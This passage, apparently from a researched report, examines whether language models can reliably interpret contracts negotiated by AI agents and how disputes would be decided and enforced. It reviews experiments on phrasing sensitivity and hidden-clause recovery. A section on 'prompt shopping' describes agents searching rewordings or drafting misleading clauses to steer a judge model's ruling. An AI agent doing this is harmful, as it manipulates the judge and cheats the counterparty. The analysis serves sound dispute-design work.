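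Purushothama and colleagues tested both points on insurance. Each of their 138 scenarios defines what a policy covers and then describes a loss. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages a satellite navigation device in the car. For an earlier study, researchers had asked 1,338 Americans whether the policies covered these losses, and collected about 30 answers per scenario. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models the same question in nine forms, such as "is John covered—yes or no?", "no or yes?", and "do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?"

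Models gave the same verdict on all nine forms of the question in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. For the larger Llama models, changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by about 45 percentage points.

This result is less damning for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. It gave the same verdict for all nine forms of the question in only five of the 138 scenarios, but for at least seven forms in 125 of them. The double negative, which people also find hard, changed its answers most. Still, averaged over all the forms, about 18% of its answers went against its own majority when only the grammar of the question had changed, which is too often for a party to want it judging a $3,000 dispute.

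GPT-4 also matched the human answers most closely. Its responses to the plain yes-or-no question accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people thought the policy applied. With a cutoff chosen in hindsight to fit the human data, it predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Some of its mistakes were strange. In one scenario, a policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source", and a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked. Only 17% of people thought the policy applied, but GPT-4 was almost certain it did.

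Apart from GPT-4, the models had received little training beyond predicting text and, in some cases, following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's argument that training on an enormous amount of text is enough. The results are good evidence against that argument but weak evidence about current judge models. Even the May 2026 version of the paper relies on models released in 2024 or earlier.

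### Rewording a close question

Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, tested newer models on five disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article. He used a model to reword each dispute 2,000 times, and concluded that the models' judgments depend heavily on the phrasing, the model and how a researcher extracts the answer. Arbel and Hoffman, whose proposal he was criticising, have since used his figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict changed.

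| Dispute | Rewordings that reversed GPT-4.1's verdict |
|---|---|
| First | at most 1.8% |
| Second | at most 3.0% |
| Third | 2% to 9% |
| Fourth | 28% to 52% |
| Fifth | 31% to 47% |

(The table lists the disputes by how often the verdict changed, not in Choi's order.)

GPT-4.1's verdicts were therefore fairly stable on three disputes and close to random on two. All five came from hard appeals, and a small change of wording can be expected to change the verdict when a question is closely balanced. Rewording can also test whether a question is balanced. If a judge model changes its verdict on 40% of the rewordings, the clause is unclear, and the parties would be unwise to treat the first answer as its meaning. But the test result also depends on how the model's judgment is extracted. For one dispute, one extraction method implied a reversal rate of at least 28%, while another implied a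 rate of at most 3.5%.

Choi also compared models with people on deliberately divisive questions, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. On average, the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 20 to 24 percentage points from the mean human answer. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical individual's answer was 21 to 23 points away, which they take as a defence of the models. That defence works if the alternative is a single judge's intuition. But asking a model was about as informative as asking one member of the public, and a survey of a hundred people would come much closer to the mean.

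Models that reason before they answer appear to give more stable answers. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues (2026), reported by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording but still didn't match human judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, finds that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, though they sometimes give an implausible answer when they must answer yes or no.

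Stability also differs between models of the same generation. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal test questions as a calm layperson and then a distressed one would ask them. At least one of the three frontier models tested was almost unaffected, but others were affected more. Reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency either. In another study that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial reasoning models which side should win a case, and sometimes got different answers from the same model to an identical prompt.

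### A hidden clause as the answer key

In a 2026 experiment, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had written, and described an event that the clause covered. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four accounts of what the missing clause provided. The experimenters could check these choices against the hidden clause, which answers the complaint that nobody can grade a model's interpretations.

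The main test used three contracts from American court files. In the first case, a talent agency booked a rapper who had to cancel because of an injury, and the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In the second, an injured worker settled with his employer without telling his lawyers, and the clause still entitled the lawyers to their full percentage. The third involved a supply contract between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. The tea company forecast that it would need about 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them, but a clause let the manufacturer charge for stock it held because of a forecast.

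The 465 laypeople who took part picked the right answer 55% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached about 59%. Six language models, each run 20 times without web access, averaged 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4 scored between 88% and 97%, Qwen 3.6 scored 82%, and GLM 5.1 scored 70%.

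The models struggled most with the bottle contract. In 84 of 120 runs, they correctly answered that the tea company had to pay because the manufacturer had relied on its forecast. None of those 84 runs correctly answered a follow-up question about how much it had to pay. Under the hidden clause, the manufacturer could choose between the current market price, $8,950, and its materials and storage costs, $6,400. In 81 of the 84 runs, the model instead chose the contract price of $8,516, presumably because the first section of the contract listed prices. A judge model could therefore find the right party liable but order the wrong payment.

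Across all three contracts, the models answered both the main question and the follow-up correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. Some of the 88% therefore reflects a correct general idea of who should win rather than an accurate reading of the clause's details.

The answer key for the bottle contract also involved some interpretation. The clause required both that the manufacturer held the stock because of a forecast and that the stock had become obsolete, been in storage for more than three months or remained when the contract ended. One answer marked wrong was that the tea company had to pay because the bottles had been in storage for a long time. Arbel and Hoffman concede that this answer is tempting and that the clause's grammar is awkward. Checking answers against a real clause is much better than having nothing to check against, but someone still has to interpret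 the clause.

### What the models knew before they read the contract

A model might recover a hidden clause because the rest of the contract implies it, or because most contracts of that kind contain it. To distinguish these explanations, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side, and in another test gave the models only the contract's title.

They also ran a larger test on 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. A model outside the group of six wrote the questions, and another classified each hidden clause by whether it followed the usual market or legal rule.

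| What the models read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the titles of the three contracts | 68% |
| The 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Those with a usual clause hidden | 93.6% |
| Those with an unusual clause hidden | 59.8% |

With only the titles, the models did as well on the bottle contract and the lawyers' fee as they did with the full text. For the talent agency, their accuracy without the contract dropped almost to the level of guessing. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

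The larger test rules out memorisation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, before companies filed 112 of the 119 contracts, and they performed just as well on those. The models did best on standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate individually, such as indemnities (61%), under which one party promises to cover the other's losses.

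The models were about 60% accurate on unusual clauses, far above the 25% expected from guessing, which shows that they used the text. Arbel and Hoffman add that this accuracy is higher than that of every group of people they tested. That comparison is unfair to the people, who saw only the three original contracts and none of the unusual clauses among the 119.

Another test by Arbel and Hoffman comes closer to what a judge model would have to do. Three models read a neutral description of a dispute and answered yes or no to whether a given party should win. In the first 60 agreements, they were right 76% of the time without seeing the contract and 82% of the time with it. Arbel and Hoffman then selected the disputes that were hard to guess from a larger set of 145 agreements. On those, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. The starting figure is low because they selected hard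 cases. The contract helped, but it only brought the models to about the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The overall figures probably overstate how well these models would do on disputes that reach a ruling. Based on the averages in the table, only about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual. As Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge, the two sides tend to settle when they can predict the answer, so unusual terms should be more common in the cases that remain. If half of those cases depended on unusual terms, accuracy would be (93.6% + 59.8%) / 2, or about 77%.

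### When every model makes the same mistake

Two firms worried about a mistaken ruling might ask several models and go with the majority. This works well if the models make different mistakes. In the test on 119 contracts, each of the six models was wrong on about 13%, and all six were wrong on the same five contracts. If their mistakes had been independent, the probability of all six being wrong on a given contract would have been 0.13⁶, or about five in a million.

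Some overlap is natural because some contracts are harder than others. But a model that audited these five hidden clauses classified all of them as reversing a common rule. One of them let a company that had licensed some rights pass them on to anyone without asking the owner. All six models also chose the same wrong answer on two of the five contracts.

Arbel and Hoffman measured how closely the models' mistakes went together. The correlation between two models' errors, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they always coincided, averaged 0.54. If each model is wrong with probability p and the correlation is ρ, then the chance that a second model is wrong when the first one is wrong is

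p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.13 + 0.54 × 0.87 ≈ 0.60.

When one model misreads a clause, a second would therefore misread it too, in the same way or a different one, about 60% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a panel of models is no substitute for independent checking. They suggest looking more closely at a contract when the models disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but the models disagreed little or not at all on the five contracts they interpreted worst. A contract that names a panel would also need a rule for ties, since no answer won a strict majority of their six models on eight contracts.

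People with the same legal training also make some of the same mistakes. Lawyers did worse than laypeople on the question about the bottle contract. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought that only a signed order could oblige the tea company to pay, which is a sensible guess about ordinary supply contracts. A firm can look for a lawyer from a different trade or tradition, but six models from six companies had apparently learned much the same conventions.

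### How far the evidence conflicts

Arbel and Hoffman report that models' interpretations mostly match each other and the contract, while Purushothama and colleagues report that even the same model gives inconsistent answers. These findings are compatible because Arbel and Hoffman tested leading models of early 2026 on whole contracts, whereas Purushothama and colleagues mainly tested much smaller and older models that read one definition and had to answer immediately. Arbel and Hoffman's result also held when they varied the order of the answers and the prompts, and Petersen and colleagues' work on GPT-5 suggests that instability has declined. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the nine unanimous verdicts out of 2,070 as evidence against a current judge model.

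The evidence of improvement is more about consistency than accuracy. GPT-5's answers became more consistent but didn't match people's well, and the six models in the masking experiment were consistently wrong about the bottles' price. For a firm with an unusual contract, a consistent model may be worse than an inconsistent one, because asking again won't reveal the mistake. Companies have released stronger models since these studies, which could produce different results.

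The objection that meaning has no ground truth still applies to some questions about a contract, including the fruit agents' dispute. Arbel and Hoffman have shown that the question of what a missing clause said does have a checkable answer. If the agents had written "frozen strawberries are allowed after a frost at $17 a crate" and somebody had deleted the line, a model might recover it from the rest of the deal. But the agents wrote only "reasonable substitutions", which one may have understood as C₁ and the other as C₂, so there is no deleted line to recover.

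A model asked to predict the missing rule would still answer, probably by describing what firms in the berry trade usually agree. That may be a sensible way to settle the matter, but it would be construction, not interpretation. The models' 88% record doesn't apply to it, because no clause exists that could make the answer right or wrong. Arbel and Hoffman don't extend their claims to parties who disagreed, or would have disagreed if they had discussed the point, though they guess that such cases are a minority of contract disputes.

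Grimmelmann and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for ambiguous terms. That doesn't mean a judge model should never rule on them, because human judges also have to decide when there is no answer to find. But human judges are expected to give reasons that the losing side can examine, and a model can write persuasive reasons for whichever answer it gives.

### Contracts written by agents

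The contracts in the masking experiment came from companies and their lawyers, who repeat themselves. Under another section of the talent agency's contract, for example, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman compare a contract to a weak radio signal, which a receiver can reconstruct because the message is redundant. They cite an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that ordinary English is about 50% redundant.

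The fruit agents' single-sentence agreement has very little redundancy. It contains a quantity, a price and two vague words, and a judge model could hardly infer a rule about frozen fruit from a price of $20 a crate. The agents in Sajja and colleagues' simulation wrote longer contracts but left out the contingency clauses that would help a reader work out how the parties had divided the risks. A model interpreting such contracts would have to rely more on general expectations, and the models failed when they did this with unusual deals.

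However, if the negotiating agents and the judge are similar models, the judge might be better at predicting what those agents would have written than what a lawyer would have written. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers could let agents negotiate several hundred contracts, then hide a clause in each and compare how well judge models from the same company and from other companies predict it. A good score would show only that the models have similar habits, which the two principals may not share.

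Existing tests on agents' own agreements don't show how well models interpret ambiguous terms. The judge model in CT-Bench almost never approved a move the players hadn't agreed on, but the agreements named exact squares. Models reproduced up to 90% of Polymarket's disputed outcomes, but people had written those rules, and the models often had to establish facts as well as interpret the wording.

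### A judge that both sides can consult

Two agents that expect a particular model to settle their disputes can consult that model before it rules, when they draft or argue about the contract.

Waldon and colleagues slightly altered the questions that Newsom had put to chatbots to get the opposite answer, and succeeded in both of his cases. Purushothama and colleagues call trying prompts until one gives the desired result "prompt shopping".

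A low rate of reversals offers little protection against it. Suppose a judge model's ruling on frozen strawberries changes with only 3% of rewordings, the upper limit for the second dispute in the table of Choi's results. A supplier that submits one question without testing it has at most a 3% chance of hitting a wording that reverses the ruling. If its agent tries 100 rewordings in private and their effects are independent, the chance of finding at least one that works is

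1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The real chance could be lower, since similar rewordings probably have similar effects, or higher, since an agent can learn from failed attempts. Either way, averaging over random rewordings does not measure how the judge performs against someone who searches for the most effective one.

Arbel and Hoffman would require each side to disclose its model, version, prompt and settings so that the other can run its own query. A human judge could then see if one side's question was loaded. Two agents with a $3,000 dispute probably won't pay for a human judge, but they can agree on the exact question when they sign the contract. The supplier could still choose how to describe the delivery.

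Fixing the question put to the judge model makes drafting more important. The supplier's agent could write 100 versions of the substitution clause, ask the model how it would rule on frozen fruit under each, and propose the one that sounds strictest to the buyer but still allows frozen fruit. The buyer's agent can run the same check before it signs. If both do so, they know how the model will rule, even if the clause looks vague to an outsider.

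Arbel and Hoffman expect such testing to make accidental gaps much rarer. If a gap survives testing, they argue, both sides may have seen the model's prediction and accepted it, in which case applying it enforces their choice. Or one side may have disliked the prediction and kept quiet because raising the issue could have ended the negotiation. They suggest checking whether both parties had access to the prediction and whether they had tried and failed to agree on the point. These arguments are based on reasoning about how parties would behave, and no experiment has yet observed agents behaving this way.

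The two sides may also test their judge on different events. The supplier knows its fields and will ask about frost, while the buyer may ask mostly about late lorries. Only the supplier would then know how the judge rules on frost-damaged fruit.

An agent might be able to exploit these errors. The six models tended to assume the usual terms, so a party that has won an unusual concession has most to lose from vague wording. Suppose berry contracts normally allow frozen substitutes, and the buyer pays $22 a crate instead of $20 to exclude them. If the contract mentions only "premium substitutions", a judge model may well apply the normal rule, letting the supplier send frozen fruit and keep the extra $2. The buyer's agent should write the exclusion out in full. The bottle contract suggests that an agent might also place a convenient figure prominently in the text, hoping the model will apply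 it where it doesn't belong. Both tactics are conjectures based on mistakes that models made when nobody was trying to mislead them.

The firms could try to prevent this by choosing the judge at random from several models once a dispute has begun. An agent would then have to find a clause or argument that works on most of them. Tricks that depend on one model's response to a particular phrase might not work on the others, since models differ in how sensitive they are to wording. But the models would probably share a bias towards usual terms, given that a second model also failed on about 60% of the contracts that the first got wrong.

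## Who has the last word on meaning

Suppose a judge model with an excellent record rules that the 150 frozen crates were a "reasonable substitution". Even if the ruling is correct, the buyer can still refuse to pay the $3,000 unless the law or an earlier agreement makes the ruling binding. The fruit firms therefore need an interpreter that reads contracts well and whose decision the losing side has to accept.

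### Five possible interpreters

The firms could leave the question to their agents or their managers, or take it to a court, an arbitrator or a named model. An arbitrator is a private person whose decision both sides have agreed to obey, and courts usually enforce that decision. The table uses the same invented costs as before, $2,000 a side with lawyers and $50 a side with a judge model.

| Interpreter | Independence | Cost and speed | Reasons and appeal | What makes the decision stick |
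|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two agents | none | cents, in seconds | no reasons needed; either can ask its manager | agreement, or holding the money |
| The two managers | none | an hour of each manager's time | no reasons needed; no appeal | agreement, and the wish to keep trading |
| A court | high | $2,000 a side or more, over months | usually public reasons; appeal | officials can seize the loser's money |
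| An arbitrator | high, if neither side has ties to the arbitrator | often less than a court, over weeks or months | usually private reasons; little appeal | a court enforces the award |
| A named model | depends on who built and chose it | $50 a side, in minutes | reasons that may not be the real ones; appeal only if the contract allows it | the contract, and so a court or whoever holds the money |

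The managers have an advantage over the others because they don't have to decide what the words meant. They can split the $3,000 and agree on a price for frozen crates after the next frost. But if 1% of deals led to a dispute, a firm whose agents make 10,000 deals a month would need 100 such conversations a month, many of them about less money than the managers' time is worth.

Speed matters more for fruit than for most goods. While the lorry is at the gate, the supplier can still sell the frozen fruit to somebody else, and the buyer can still look for fresh fruit. A model's ruling within two minutes can affect what happens to the crates, whereas a court ruling after eight months can only settle who pays for them.

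A named model's independence is harder to judge. Neither firm employs it, but its developer may also have supplied one firm's agent, and either side may have practised on it.

### Proving which words the agents agreed on

An outside interpreter first needs the right text of the agreement. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* counted more than twenty protocols in March 2026 that let agents find services, negotiate or pay, but none that dealt with what happens when a transaction goes wrong. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, and Integra Ledger, which makes tamper-evident records of legal documents, launched the Legal Context Protocol to fill part of this gap.

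The supplier starts by putting a small file at a standard address on its website. Under the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch draft, this file needs only one entry, a link to the terms. The terms must be a separate file that an agent can download, not a section of a web page. If the terms are private, the link can lead to a notice that the supplier will provide them at the time of the deal.

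In the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent next retrieves the terms for this particular deal and computes their fingerprint before paying. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 64-character string. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the result matches the fingerprint quoted for the deal, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint. Each side keeps a copy of the terms.

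If the supplier later produced a version with the wording "reasonable substitutions, including frozen fruit", that version's fingerprint wouldn't match the one in the payment record, so an arbitrator could reject it without trusting either firm's files.

Firms can use as much of the Legal Context Protocol as a deal justifies. Its *Appendix E*, also a draft from before the launch, relates four levels to American and European contract law.

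| Level | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The agent can find the terms, and going ahead counts as accepting them | Which version applied, and whether this kind of acceptance binds an agent's principal |
| 2. Provable | The fingerprint identifies the exact document | Whether the buyer expressly agreed to it |
| 3. Signed | The buyer's digital signature covers the fingerprint and the time | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
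| 4. Integrated | The file specifies where disputes go and which jurisdiction applies | Whether a court in that jurisdiction will enforce those choices |

At level 4, the dispute clause that gives an arbitrator power can have its own fingerprint, so the arbitrator can also check that nobody has altered the clause.

No level settles what the words mean. According to the appendix, the record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry", which is fair for questions about which document applied and who signed it. But when the words fit two readings, interpreters ask what the parties understood, and a supplier that reads the clause as C₁ will compute the same fingerprint as a buyer that reads it as C₂. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", and its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* lists models' mistakes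 and doubts about agents' authority as problems that the protocol doesn't solve.

The protocol can still help with meaning indirectly. The agents can include a definition of "fresh" and the two messages they consider important in the fingerprinted file. Neither firm can then deny that these are part of the contract.

### If the courts have to supply the rules

The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (2026) summarises a paper by Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, and David Hoffman, who argue that agents need such arrangements soon. Online shopping became reliable because it developed rules and procedures that assumed a person was giving consent. McCormack and Hoffman doubt that the market alone will produce equivalents for agents. Until those exist, courts and regulators will decide disputes with doctrines designed for people,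 and the results will probably be expensive, inconsistent and hard to predict.

Consumer Finance Monitor, which interviewed them both, adds that an agent can repeat one error across thousands of transactions, which could lead to class actions. If a supplier's agent misread the same term and sent frozen crates to 2,000 buyers, each with $3,000 at stake, the total would be $6 million.

McCormack's organisation sells the main alternative to courts, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Courts have adapted to automated trading before, as in the Singapore case about cryptocurrency software, and they publish their reasons for others to use. For small deals, the greater danger may be that courts never supply any rules, because hardly anyone will spend $2,000 on a claim for $3,000. A single disagreement over 150 crates probably wouldn't reach a court, though a class action over 2,000 deliveries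 would.

### Arbitrators who use AI

Arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit, and the American Arbitration Association now offers a version in which a model does much of the work. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced it for construction disputes. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service now also covers commercial disputes if there are only two parties, both opt in, and documents alone are enough to decide the case, so the dispute over the frozen crates would qualify.

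A human arbitrator decides, despite the service's name. Each firm submits its arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them for the firms to check. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The firms never see the analysis or the draft. They could correct a summary that gave the wrong number of crates, but if the draft adopted C₁ for a bad reason, only the arbitrator could catch the mistake.

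The association reports savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. If the cost savings applied to everything the firms would spend, each side's cost would fall from $2,000 to between $1,100 and $1,300. A buyer with an even chance of recovering $3,000 has an expected recovery of $1,500, so the claim would become just worth bringing.

An award is also at risk if the arbitrator leaves too much to a model. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline.

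Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains the court's reasoning that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. In the court's view, this arbitrator had in effect handed the decision to somebody else by basing his reasoning on sources he never checked. The court didn't ban arbitrators from using AI, and it accepted that minor citation errors would not justify annulling an award.

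The ruling supports arguments both for and against a contract that names a model as the judge. If both firms chose the model, nobody has delegated the decision without their consent. But the court also doubted that AI can exercise discretion and worried about public confidence in justice, and the firms can't remove those concerns by agreement. They would be safer if a human arbitrator treated the model's answer as evidence and then issued the award, although this would cost more.

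The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes automating more of the process, with standard messages that let one agent file a claim against another and let both submit evidence. A panel of models, people or both then issues a signed award with findings, reasoning and a remedy. Each entry in the case log contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an early entry without leaving a trace. The protocol was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired in April 2026.

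Kotecha's example is a $5,000 claim against a service that took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. A computer can check the response time from a log. For disputes that need legal judgment, the draft provides for a binding decision but leaves the legal framework to the parties. A panel deciding the fruit dispute would receive well-organised evidence but would still have to choose between C₁ and C₂.

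### Naming a model in the contract

Parties can also choose the interpreter when they write the contract. Arbel and Hoffman propose a choice-of-model clause, which names the AI model and the procedure for resolving unclear or missing terms. Their simplest version sends disputes over these terms "in the first instance" to a given model and version "or any successor", under a protocol the parties specify. The protocol should fix the prompt and the tools the model can use, because a model with web access might find information about the parties and their dispute.

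Parties can also name a panel of models or reserve some questions for a court. A fuller clause for the fruit deal might read:

> If either party disputes a deduction, models A, B and C will each read this agreement and the delivery log, without web access, and answer the question "How many dollars may the buyer deduct?" The middle answer is final. If a model is no longer available, its developer's newest model replaces it.

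The panel uses the middle of its three answers, so it can't tie. If the answers are $0, $900 and $3,000, the buyer may deduct $900 ($6 for each frozen crate). Because models share many of their mistakes, the firms could also send the case to a human arbitrator if the answers differ by more than $1,000, though that wouldn't catch a mistake all three make.

Arbel and Hoffman concede that some courts may not accept clauses that name a model to interpret an agreement. They compare these clauses to references to outside standards, which courts have enforced for more than a century. For example, derivatives traders adopt an industry association's definitions, and one company's agreement gives undefined words their meaning in Merriam-Webster's dictionary. The comparison supports the parties' freedom to choose, but it isn't exact, because a named model picks one sense of a word like "fresh", whereas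 a reader using a dictionary has to pick from the several senses listed.

Another difficulty arises when a model named in a contract is retired. If the contract doesn't specify a version, Arbel and Hoffman would read the name to include later versions, so parties who want to freeze the model would have to say so. They cite a 2006 case in which a federal court in Connecticut held that a reference to industry rules included later revisions, because the parties knew the rules would change. They also cite a drafting manual that takes the opposite view, that a reference with no version specified means the version in force at signing.

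Arbel and Hoffman's default works better for industry rules than for models. When an industry revises its rules, firms can read the new text to see what changed, but nobody publishes a list of the contract terms that a new model interprets differently. The buyer might sign because frozen fruit is excluded under the old model's reading, then discover in May that it is allowed under the new one's.

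Freezing the version avoids this only while the old model is available. The firms could choose a model they can download and keep. They could also save the old model's answers about the events that matter most and attach them to the contract. These answers would then work like ordinary terms, and the firms would need a model only for events that nobody had tested.

### Silence after a test

Suppose both agents run their draft through the named model before they sign. The model predicts that the contract lets the supplier send frozen strawberries after a frost, and the agents leave the wording as it is. They probably do so deliberately, but the reason could be either that both firms accepted the prediction or that the buyer disliked it and avoided the subject. Arbel and Hoffman argue that if both accepted the prediction, enforcing it is like enforcing a document that the contract refers to.

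Arbel and Hoffman leave open what a court should do about a buyer that kept quiet. One view is that the buyer knew the rule and accepted it by signing, just as firms accept legal defaults they dislike. The other is that it never agreed, so a court should apply doctrines made for that situation, such as good faith or a default that penalises one side.

Ben-Shahar's proposal for deliberate gaps lets each party enforce the deal only on the terms most favourable to the other. Here that would have the odd effect of letting whoever has the $3,000 keep it. If the buyer has withheld the money, the supplier would lose a suit for payment because it can sue only on the buyer's reading. A buyer that has already paid can seek a refund only on the supplier's reading, so it would lose too.

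Arbel and Hoffman note that a court using the test results to interpret the silence would face the usual limits on evidence from outside a written contract. Hoffman's merger clause would also be an obstacle because it stops each side from demanding the other's prompts and logs. Firms that want to rely on test results should therefore exempt them from such a clause, or add a sentence to the contract accepting specific predictions.

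With agents, the silence may also mean nothing, because the buyer's agent could run the test, receive the prediction and sign without considering it or telling the manager. Arbel and Hoffman limit their own claims for a similar reason, writing that models filling gaps in contracts written by other models "will not be tracking intent anymore, at least not human intent". Agency law can attribute the agent's signature to the buyer, but they point out that it has no rule for attributing the meaning of a clause the buyer never considered.

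### Who interprets the clause that names the interpreter

A choice-of-model clause must itself be interpreted. Arbel and Hoffman cite an objection from the legal scholar David Charny, who wrote in 1991 that "no text can completely specify its own means of interpretation." Someone reading a contract's instructions for interpretation may need further instructions to understand them.

The objection applies directly to Arbel and Hoffman's simplest clause, which covers "ambiguous" and omitted terms. The buyer can argue that "fresh" clearly excludes frozen fruit, so the clause doesn't let the model interpret it. Someone then has to decide whether the word is ambiguous. The firms could give that decision to the model too, but they could still argue about whether they had done so.

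One reply is that a procedure can settle a dispute even if the meaning of the term remains in doubt. The firms need to know who gets $3,000, which doesn't require a complete theory of "reasonable substitutions", and they can agree to accept an answer that may be wrong.

This reply works better for some procedures than for others. The longer clause for the fruit deal applies when a party disputes a deduction. Both firms can see that event in their messages, so they have less to argue about before the models begin. Asking for a number also helps, because the firms could argue about what an essay on reasonableness implied. Some points remain unclear, such as whether "this agreement" includes the messages sent before signing.

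An institution can end more of these arguments by claiming the right to settle them. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give only the association the authority to interpret and apply the rules. This rule needs interpretation too, as Charny could point out, but the association would do the interpreting, so a firm that disagreed would have nobody else to ask within the arbitration.

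A dispute can still go to court after arbitration. The Quebec award looked final until a judge annulled it, and the parties then had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The AI dispute rules of JAMS, another arbitration provider, include an optional appeal procedure for parties who want a second chance. Each extra stage can correct a mistake, but it also prolongs the dispute and adds another text whose meaning the parties can dispute.

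A ruling that ends one dispute may also leave the next one open. For example, a ruling on 150 crates doesn't establish whether the supplier may send 200 after the next frost. The sample award in Kotecha's draft lists its weight in later cases as "persuasive". The fruit firms could instead make each ruling binding for the rest of the season. That would prevent repeated disputes, but a mistake that costs $3,000 in one week would cost $30,000 if repeated for ten.

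The reply to Charny therefore holds if the procedure always produces an answer and somebody can make both sides act on it. For two ordinary firms, a court can ultimately enforce the answer.

### Agents beyond the reach of a court

Some agents have no principal that a court can reach. The principal may be anonymous, have no assets outside the agent's digital wallet, or live abroad. The Legal Context Protocol's appendix notes that arbitration awards are generally easier to enforce across borders than court judgments, but the winner still has to go to a court in the loser's country, which makes little sense for $3,000.

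An interpreter's ruling then takes effect only if the agents or their hosts (the companies that run the agents, their marketplace or their payments) carry it out. If nobody does, the party holding the money gets its way. In the frost week, the buyer has withheld $3,000, so its reading of "reasonable substitutions" would prevail. The supplier's reading would prevail if it had insisted on advance payment in a digital currency whose transactions nobody can reverse.

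The agents can avoid this by giving up control of the money before a dispute arises. Kotecha's sample award names a smart contract as the means of enforcement, and Polymarket's traders accept token-holder votes partly because software pays out on the result. The fruit firms could lock up $3,000 in the same way, to be released according to the panel's answer. This ties up money they could use elsewhere, and a firm with 100 such contracts would need $300,000 in deposits.

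A smaller deposit can be enough if refusing to comply has other costs. Let A be the amount that a ruling orders a party to pay, D the deposit it forfeits if it refuses, V the value of its future trade, and r the chance that its host cuts it off for refusing. The party does better by complying when

D + r·V ≥ A.

Suppose the panel orders the buyer to pay the $3,000, and the buyer expects to gain $20,000 from next season's trade. A 15% chance of exclusion is enough to make paying worthwhile if there is no deposit, and 10% is enough if there is a $1,000 deposit. An agent that plans to disappear after one deal has no future trade to lose, so only the deposit affects it.

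This arrangement gives the host a great deal of power. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* predicts that platforms will settle many disputes between agents by enforcing their own terms unilaterally, before any court rules. A marketplace can decline to carry out the panel's ruling, or it can apply its own definition of "fresh". Automatic enforcement doesn't fully remove this power, as the reversal of the DAO attacker's transfers showed.

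A host may also have an interest in the outcome. If a marketplace earns more from the supplier than from the buyer, it has a reason to rule that frozen strawberries are reasonable, and the buyer may have little recourse except to trade elsewhere.
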